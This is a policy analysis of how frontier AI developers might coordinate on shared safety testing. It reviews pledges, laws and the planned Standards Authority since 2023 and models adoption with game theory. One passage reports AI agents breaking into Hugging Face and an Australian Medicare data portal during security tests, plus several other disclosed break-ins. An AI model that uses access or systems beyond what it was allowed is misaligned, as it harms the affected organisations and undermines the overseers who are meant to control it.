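Responsible Care is the closest match among the certification cases because it was also a safety programme among competitors whose conduct outsiders could barely observe. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. The AI industry would also suffer as a whole after a serious accident. The accounting case is a better guide to who joins and when. Its network effect came from outsiders who could compare results, and its largest players could wait without losing much. Foreign customers may matter for both kinds of standard, since Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash (2019), in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*,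 link the worldwide spread of Responsible Care to pressure from importing countries.

There are fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, which makes it easier to negotiate a standard and to notice who has left it. Nuclear operators are also few, but frontier developers compete much harder than they do. An evaluator who found a problem would also need a regulator as willing to act as the one that backs the nuclear institute.

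## Checking the model against AI evaluation practice since 2023

AI developers have been making joint safety pledges since 2023. These pledges are the closest thing to a shared standard, though none is one in the strict sense, with the same tests, the same reporting and results that others accept. They give some evidence about when developers act together and whether they keep their pledges.

### The first frameworks and the Seoul deadline

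In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would test their models before release, partly with outside help. Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company set its own thresholds and chose its own tests.

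A few days after Google DeepMind's framework came out, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Naver and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, although xAI's was a draft.

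### A European code and a Californian law

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

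A company that signs can point to the code when regulators ask how it complies, instead of having to show compliance in some other way. It gets this benefit whether or not its rivals sign. Signing therefore looks more like the case in which *b* is 4 and adoption is always best than like a stag hunt. Meta must have seen the payoffs differently, since it stayed out even after most of its main competitors had joined.

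California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gave developers less choice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe tests, so each company must follow commitments it wrote itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

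OpenAI has tried to extend these rules to every developer. In June 2026 it proposed writing SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, which would override the states' own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company in a stag hunt would want this because it already bears the cost of complying and gains if its rivals comply too. A company that simply preferred a single federal standard to different rules in each state would also want it.

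### Tests by governments and rivals

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) access to new models before release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company. The two companies also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each used its own evaluations, so they shared access but not a standard. This exchange covered only one of the 45 possible pairs among ten companies.

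An executive order of June 2026 called for a national scheme, which Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes as voluntary. Developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, and the government would have no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finalised the framework in August but were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

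It is doubtful whether the scheme is fully voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, also treat approval before release as the administration's current approach. A developer that has submitted models for testing since June may therefore have done so to protect its next release, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

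### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) gives the date and explains that he wanted it to work like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, rather than like a new federal agency. The body would test the most powerful models before their public release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, since the body would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power.

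The government seemed interested at first. Within a week it was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, said that industry and government could soon agree on one. By August, officials had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

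Accounts of why the draft stalled differ slightly. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it didn't win enough support inside the administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which could explain the lack of support. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The companies had wanted the government to take part from the start, so each side may have been waiting for the other, like the willing but cautious firms in Farrell and Saloner's model.

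Meanwhile, the number of known incidents was growing. During a security test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models and code. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't hear of it until September. Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

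The three companies were already talking before Amodei's appeal, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and Hassabis had made his proposal before Anthropic disclosed any of its break-ins. The incidents may have made the talks more urgent, and the public alarm probably brought them into the open. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.

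Opposition was public by then too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected only to how a few companies would write them. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body.

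On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also run tests. CAISI already runs some tests, but several members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

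The Authority would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation. The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. In the stag hunt, any company can adopt the standard when it likes, but here the founders would partly decide which companies take part, and critics fear that the standard could keep out competitors. If companies such as Cohere want a standard but not this one, their dispute with the founders is closer to the battle of the sexes than to a stag hunt.

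Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, and it had similar aims. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern. The Authority would be different if it could compel its members to act, but it is unclear from the reports what powers it would have. As of early December, the companies had not announced a launch, and the earlier of their two target dates was a few weeks away.

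### Six signatures at the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump on 29 September, the date given in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Reports from December name SpaceX instead of xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, outside assessments, and a board-level committee to review progress.

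The agreement had no enforcement mechanism, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a new regulator, signed it, and Zuckerberg described it as a start. Each company would write its own controls, so it could join without accepting anyone else's tests.

A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), and agreed on deadlines with the companies on 3 December. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and until 31 January 2027 to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review compliance. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has fully defined the "key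 areas" that the controls must monitor, and LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the Authority that is supposed to certify auditors may not exist by then. Six companies could easily hire auditors who check six different things and, like the auditors in Responsible Care, don't require any particular level of performance.

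Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. It provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten general principles that followed a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

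A company looking for a common standard now has several to choose from. CEPA, a think tank, lists efforts by the G7, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations, and calls the result a cacophony. The running example has only one shared standard, which makes agreement look easier than it is.

### Whether companies follow one another

| | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
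|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **OpenAI** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Google** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| **Microsoft** | Signed | Signed | Absent | Signed |
| **Meta** | Signed | Refused | Signed | Absent |

Meta stayed out of the European code even after six comparable developers had signed in full, but joined the Joint Commitment alongside only five other companies. These choices are hard to explain if companies have the same payoffs and look only at how many others have joined. The content of the pledge and who was asking seem to have mattered more than the number of signatories. Microsoft's absence from the Joint Commitment is weak evidence of its preferences, because the White House presumably chose whom to invite and may not have invited Microsoft.

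A fair test would follow one pledge as its membership grew. The Seoul commitments come closest, because four more companies, including Nvidia, joined the original sixteen. This growth is consistent with imitation, but the later signatories may also have wanted a good reputation before the Paris summit, or may only then have started building models that the pledge covered.

Pledges that require less have attracted more companies. Twenty eventually joined the Seoul commitments and promised to write their own frameworks. Six promised the White House that they would add internal controls and hire auditors. Only three are planning an organisation that could make them follow common rules. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which announcements spread easily because companies could claim to follow a standard without doing everything it required. The comparison isn't exact, since the pledges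 had different hosts, but it is a reason not to assume that a company that signs a pledge has adopted a standard.

### Moves come in bunches

Of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks, six published theirs in February 2025. If each company had chosen a month at random between September 2023 and February 2025, the chance of six or more publishing in the same month would have been about 1 in 2,700. The companies were clearly not acting independently, which is unsurprising because they had agreed on a deadline.

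The events of 2026 were also clustered. In the 18 days from 12 to 29 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI confirmed the talks about a standards body, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards, the plan for the Authority became public, and six companies signed the Joint Commitment. Nearly every joint pledge had a host, such as a summit or the White House, and a deadline for companies to decide.

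The independent errors that the 1993 theorem relies on therefore describe these developers badly. Two of the alternatives fit better. The plan for the Authority looks like a joint move in Newton's sense, because three companies negotiated it and expected to gain. The Joint Commitment looks more like a response to a common shock, although the president's invitation is hard to separate from the incidents before it.

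One episode is too little to estimate how strongly companies respond to such shocks. If we treat the signatories as six companies out of ten, the estimated probability that a company responds is about 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.88. In the earlier calculation with common shocks, that range gives a wait of about 50 to more than 10,000 periods. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because six chief executives at one meeting did not decide independently, and what they signed wasn't a shared standard.

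### Weakening without leaving

In the model, a company either uses the shared standard or leaves it, but real companies can also stay in and do less. The published clauses that depend on rivals' behaviour let companies relax their safeguards without renouncing their commitments. Someone watching only for withdrawn signatures would miss these changes. SB 53 makes them easier to see because it requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and explain why.

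The US government has also reversed course. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the summer of 2026 his administration considered a government-backed self-regulatory body, but that September it settled for a pledge without enforcement. A modeller who treats government recognition as a fixed part of *a* would have had to change it several times in three years.

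Companies can also do less by delaying. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before finishing the framework it had promised in Seoul for that February. Neither company abandoned its commitments, but customers were using the models before they could read the documents.

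### Similar documents, different tests

| | Same tests | Same reporting | Results that others accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments** | No | Each company publishes a framework | Not provided for |
| **EU code** | No | Common requirements for signatories | By EU regulators, as evidence of compliance |
| **SB 53** | No | Common duties, including incident reports | Not provided for |
| **US testing framework** | Possibly, if the government runs them | Terms not public | By the US government |
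| **Joint Commitment** | No | Not yet defined | Depends on the auditors |
| **Standards Authority (planned)** | Undecided | Incident rules planned | Planned, through certified auditors |

Reporting has converged more than testing. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' frameworks with international risk management standards and found both convergence and divergence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a similar mix when it compared the frameworks with one another. By the strict definition, no company uses a shared standard yet.

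Government testing may come closest to common tests, since a single agency can run the same tests on every model. But CEPA reports that the United States has used a classified benchmarking process since June. If customers can't see the results, a company gains recognition from one government but no comparability, which accounts for 2 of the 5 units a company gets from joint adoption in the running example.

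A company's internal conduct matters more than any of these documents, and outsiders rarely see it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had published a framework in 2023 and signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code. If the report is right, a company can make all these pledges and still fail to act on a warning from its own staff. One case doesn't prove the pledges had no effect, since OpenAI might have been less careful without them.

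### Imitation, common pressure or law

The Joint Commitment fits at least three explanations. Companies may have signed because their rivals were signing, because the president had invited them while the public was alarmed, or because they hoped to avoid stricter rules. Duball calls the agreement a stopgap for federal legislation, and by early December there were three serious bills in Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new regulator with an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. Lawsuits are another reason to sign. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and having followed an accepted practice may help a company in court.

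A few more years of signatures might not settle the matter. Suppose four companies are outside a pledge, and each has a 10 per cent chance per quarter of joining for its own reasons. If imitation doubled this to 20 per cent, we would expect about 2.4 to join within a year, instead of 1.4. But the chance that exactly two join is 31 per cent without imitation and 35 per cent with it, so seeing two join would be almost no evidence of whether imitation was at work.

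Cases in which the three explanations lead to different predictions would be more informative. If a developer adopted its rivals' tests without a summit, a deadline or a recent incident, that would be good evidence of imitation, especially if it sold little in the countries whose laws encourage testing. A sudden rise in adoption among companies covered by a new law, with no change among the others, would suggest that the law caused it.

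The control standards that the six companies must write by 31 January 2027 may provide a small test of the model. Nobody has fully defined what the standards must cover. If the companies choose the same tests and thresholds, they probably copied one another or agreed in private, since the deadline alone would not produce that result. A modeller would still need to check whether they had hired the same auditor, which could also explain the match.

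## Changing the game so that adoption lasts

With the payoffs in the running example, ten companies that err 10 per cent of the time would keep a shared standard for about 78 periods on average, and would then need about 110,000 periods to get it back. Governments, customers or the companies themselves could change the payoffs, and several companies could arrange to adopt together, but neither measure does much good without the other.

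### Three levers

Each row below the first changes one payoff and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Critical number of adopters | Errors that start adoption | Errors that end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Lone adopter's payoff *b* rises from 0 to 1.5 | 4.9 | 5 | 6 |
| Holdout's payoff *c* falls from 3 to 1 | 4.6 | 5 | 6 |
| Joint payoff *a* rises from 5 to 7 | 4.9 | 5 | 6 |

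All three changes lower the adoption threshold from 0.6 to 3/7 and make the shared standard stochastically stable. At an error rate of 10 per cent, adoption takes about 610 periods to arise and then lasts about 6,800, so in the long run the companies use the standard about 92 per cent of the time.

If a regulator accepted a lone adopter's results at once, and this gave the adopter half of the 3 that recognition is worth when everyone has adopted, its payoff would rise to 1.5. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude from their race experiment that policy may have to make safe development viable even under competitive pressure, which points towards this kind of measure. Sharing the cost of tests also helps a lone adopter. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions consortia in which rival laboratories share safety benchmarks and evaluation platforms. But this saving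 raises *a* as well as *b*, because an adopter gets it whether or not its rivals adopt, and a saving of only 1 per adopter is enough to give five errors against six.

Procurement mainly changes *c*. A buyer who needs AI can insist on results from the shared tests only if some supplier has them, so a holdout loses contracts when its rivals have adopted the standard and loses little when nobody has. Liability has a similar effect if a court judges a company's care by what its competitors do. Insurers can add pressure. The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, notes that they sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet an approved standard.

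The joint payoff might reach 7 if several governments agreed to accept the same results, so that one round of testing was enough to enter all their markets.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This recruiting advantage raises *b* for a company that has the practice and lowers *c* for one that doesn't. It does little for *a*, because a practice that every company follows no longer draws recruits to any particular one. The evidence is Amodei's own experience, and he has an interest in it being believed.

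The levers also differ in cost. Nobody receives *b* or *c* when every company has adopted the standard or none has, so a subsidy for lone adopters or a loss of contracts for holdouts has a cost only while the group is divided. Raising *a* by 2 costs someone 20 per period as long as all ten companies use the standard. Supporting early adopters therefore looks like the best value, provided they believe the support will come when they need it.

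All three changes are only just large enough. To make adoption the stochastically stable outcome with a single change, *b* has to exceed 1.4, *c* has to be below 1.6, or *a* has to exceed 6.75. If the model omits a gain of 1 that a holdout gets from releasing early, the true value of *c* is 4. Raising *b* to 1.5 is then not enough, because it still takes seven errors to start adoption and only four to end it.

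### The right convention, 150 years late

With quarterly reviews, 610 periods is more than 150 years. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the wait is about 41 million periods. The lever has made separate tests the less stable convention, but five of the ten companies still have to err at the same time for the group to abandon it.

Using any two of the levers together reverses the original count, so four errors start adoption and seven end it, and the wait falls to about 78 periods. With all three, three errors are enough to start adoption and the wait is 14 periods, or three and a half years. These short waits depend on companies making mistakes fairly often. If they err 1 per cent of the time, the wait is about 8,800 periods even with all three levers.

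The two-firm race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar difficulty. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until safety research or the other firm catches up. In another, both firms race. Faster safety research does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when it advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, so better conditions may make restraint possible without leading anyone to adopt it.

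If seven companies adopt the standard together, they avoid the wait, but with the original payoffs adoption then lasts only 78 periods on average. With one lever in place, five companies are enough, and adoption lasts 6,800 periods.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same worry, that no lab can risk slowing down alone. A company gives up more by slowing down than by adopting common tests, but one that adopts them alone has the same problem on a smaller scale.

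A conditional pledge is one way to reduce the risk of adopting the standard alone. Each company promises to adopt the standard if a stated number of companies sign by a certain date. If too few sign, the pledge lapses and the companies keep their own tests, so a company loses almost nothing by signing.

The number needs some care. The last column below assumes that each of the ten companies signs with probability 0.6, independently of the others.

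| Signatories needed | Payoff to each if only they adopt | Same, with *a* = 7 | Chance that enough sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 95% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 83% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 63% |
| 7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 38% |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 0.6% |

A sensible choice is the smallest number at which signatories earn more than the 3 they would get from their own tests. That is seven with the original payoffs and five when *a* is 7, so the lever more than doubles the chance that the pledge takes effect. Setting the number lower attracts enough signatures more easily but leaves the signatories at a loss until others join, and they may not stay. Requiring all ten gives any single company a veto. (In practice companies would be more willing to sign when the number is high, so the last column exaggerates the differences.)

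Which companies sign a pledge can matter more than how many sign. In the earlier case, customers compare any company with one of three large rivals four times as often as with a small one. The three large companies and two small ones would then all gain by adopting the standard together. A pledge could name the large companies instead of just counting signatures.

If the game is really a prisoner's dilemma, with *c* = 6, a pledge that needs only seven of the ten companies gives each one a reason to stay out. Signatories would earn 3.3 each and the others 5.3, so every company would hope to be one of the three outside. Only a pledge that needs all ten removes this incentive, and even then each company would gain by breaking it later.

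Each company also needs to know that the others have really adopted the standard. Suppose seven sign, but three only pretend to run the tests, and outsiders find out. The four real adopters then earn 1.7 each and have reason to stop. An evaluator should therefore confirm before the starting date that each signatory can run the tests, and keep checking afterwards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls evaluators embedded in each company the key step for verifying joint commitments, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, but Amodei thinks common safety standards need coordination across the industry.

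### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the two-team race described earlier, in which an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but risks losing everything. Before the race, each team can offer to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both teams offer.

The population contains five types of team. The first pledges to be safe and keeps its word, but is unsafe towards teams that refuse to pledge. The second does the same and also punishes cheats. The third pledges and then cheats, the fourth refuses to pledge and is openly unsafe, and the fifth refuses but is safe anyway. Punishment reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. In one version of the model, punishing slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so it still beats the cheat. In the other, the punisher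 loses all its speed. Teams copy those that do better, and occasionally try another strategy at random.

Which type of team prevails depends on the risk of a setback. When the risk is low, openly unsafe teams dominate, and in this model that is the better outcome because teams gain more from fast development than they lose from the risk. At intermediate risk, teams that pledge and punish cheats dominate. When the risk is high, teams are safe without any pledge. Some cheats can survive if punishing them greatly lowers the punisher's own payoff.

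The alternative is to punish all unsafe conduct, whether or not a team has promised anything. Han and colleagues found that when punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it suppresses fast development even where the risk is low, which they call over-regulation. Where the risk is intermediate and punishment burdens the punisher heavily, unsafe conduct remains common. Pledges reduce both problems, whether a rival or an outside institution does the punishing. A weaker institutional penalty causes less over-regulation but also makes less difference at intermediate risk.

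The simplified payoffs used earlier for this race show why pledges help. At a setback risk of 0.6, two safe teams get 1 each and two unsafe teams get 0.6 each. Without pledges, an unsafe team gets 1.2 against a safe team, which gets 0. If teams pledge to be safe only towards others who have pledged, a team that refuses gets 0.6 against everyone. This makes *b* and *c* equal to *d*, so a team that pledges loses nothing against a refuser and gains 0.4 against another signatory. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe teams get 1.2 each, so refusing is better. Teams therefore make the right choice without a regulator having to know the risk.

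An evaluation standard can't copy this exactly, because a developer can't test a model when dealing with one rival and leave the same model untested when dealing with another. A pledge with a minimum number of signatories is the nearest equivalent for ten companies, but Han and colleagues model only pairs and leave larger agreements to future work. They also count only the teams' own gains and losses. If a setback hurt people outside the industry, more of the "over-regulation" would be worthwhile.

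### Why brokers can't leave FINRA

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which is a private body with unusual legal backing. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong to a registered association, which for most firms means FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rule changes and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine or expel a member, and an expelled firm generally can't keep dealing in securities with the public.

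If the law barred AI companies outside the standard from selling their models, those companies would still have costs but no sales, so *c* and *d* would both fall below *b*. Adopting would then be best whatever the others did. The game would no longer be a stag hunt, and there would be no need to count errors or signatures.

A voluntary association can't punish a member by more than membership is worth, because the member can leave. In the running example, expulsion lowers a company's payoff from 5 to 3 per period, a loss of 2. With the audits assumed earlier, the penalty for pretending to run the tests has to exceed 5, so expulsion has to last at least three periods. Expulsion might be enough, but only if the other members are willing to expel a large company and customers care that they did. The planned Authority's powers are still unclear, and Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation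 insufficient for AI.

The case against self-regulation is strong on this point. Responsible Care never expelled a member for ignoring its codes, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the September accord as inviting companies to press ahead and police themselves. Defenders can reply that a private body could start sooner and a law could give it force later. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation with testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. But companies that already have an association that suits them may lobby against the law meant to strengthen it.

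### Competitors who agree on tests

Companies that negotiate a joint move also have to consider competition law. According to The Monopoly Problem, US courts have not generally supported a bare agreement among rivals to restrain innovation, although a serious enough threat might change that. Competitors left to choose how much to innovate will choose the most profitable amount.

Courts treat standard-setting much more leniently. Some 600 private organisations set standards in the United States, and courts judge genuine standard-setting under the "rule of reason". A challenger has to prove that the organisation has market power and that its standard actually limits competition in price or quality. In a case about commercial refrigerators, the court upheld a standard because the challenger hadn't shown that the organisation discriminated against it or acted in a manifestly anticompetitive way.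 Members may even agree not to use a product they have identified as unsafe.

A pledge to run common tests therefore seems fairly safe, while a pledge to slow down together is much riskier. A testing pledge could start to resemble a pledge to slow down if the tests delay every release by months. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats. That exemption is narrower than either kind of pledge.

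Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need a wider exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The refrigerator case suggests that the companies could start without an exemption if they limit themselves to common tests.

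### Writing the rules for everyone else

Past cases support the worry about exclusion. The Monopoly Problem recounts how makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes inside a fire-safety association to reject plastic conduit regardless of its merits. The association reversed itself under threat of an antitrust suit, and builders now use plastic conduit widely. In another case, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve. Both standards concerned safety, and the members who abused them presumably gave safety as their reason.

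AI companies could get a similar result without rigging a vote. Suppose the tests cost a small developer 2.5 more than they cost a large one. The small developer would earn 2.5 under full adoption, less than the 3 it earned when everyone had their own tests. If procurement rules cut *c* to 1, it would join anyway and end up 0.5 worse off than before the standard existed, while its large rivals gained 2 each. Raising *b* by paying for tests would be better for the small developer than penalising holdouts.

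Developers of open models have a different problem, because once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. A standard that required withdrawal or monitoring would exclude open models regardless of their test results. Such a rule may be justified if a model is dangerous enough, but the justification should come from evidence of the danger and not from the business model of whoever wrote the rule.

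The usual remedies are open membership, fees that depend on size, and tests that apply only above a certain level of capability. Outsiders can also sue, as the conduit case shows, but lawsuits are slow, and an AI safety test may be out of date before the case is decided.

### Weak tests that stay

A group can adopt the wrong standard and keep it. Ziosi writes that policymakers risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

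Suppose all ten companies use a weak set of tests and earn 5 each. If they all used a better set, they would earn 6 each, but a company that used it alone would earn nothing. A company that kept the old tests while the others moved would earn 3. Seven companies would have to switch by mistake in the same period, so the wait for the better set to take over is again about 110,000 periods. Penalties for not using the official tests would make switching harder, because they would also fall on a company that replaced those tests with better ones. A company could run both sets, but it would have to pay for both.

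Scheduled revision lets adopters all move together on a set date instead of relying on an unlikely coincidence. They agree at the start that an outside group will update the tests every year and that old results will expire. Such a schedule also answers Hassabis's demand for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", which Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes from his July proposal.

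The drawback of revising the tests is that all the companies reconsider adoption at the same time. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving at each revision. With the original payoffs, four departures end the standard, so a revision destroys it 35 per cent of the time, or about once in three years. With one lever in place, six companies must leave to end the standard, and it lasts about 21 years. With two levers, seven must leave, and it lasts about 94 years. Replacing a few tests at a time would also help. If that cut each company's chance of leaving to 10 per cent, the standard would last for about 78 revisions even with the original payoffs.

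Someone also has to choose the new tests. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. Independence would make it harder for the largest developers to weaken the tests or design them to disadvantage a rival. But companies would have to accept tests they haven't seen, chosen by people who don't bear the cost.

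If *a* is 7 and companies expect the outsiders' tests to cost each adopter 1 more, the payoffs become 6, −1, 3 and 3. It then takes seven errors to start adoption and four to end it, as in the original game. Customers might trust independent results more, but the added trust would have to be worth more than 2 to each company if all of them adopted to restore the balance, because a lone adopter pays the extra cost and gets none of the benefit. It would be cheaper for a government to pay for the additional tests, at least until enough companies have joined.
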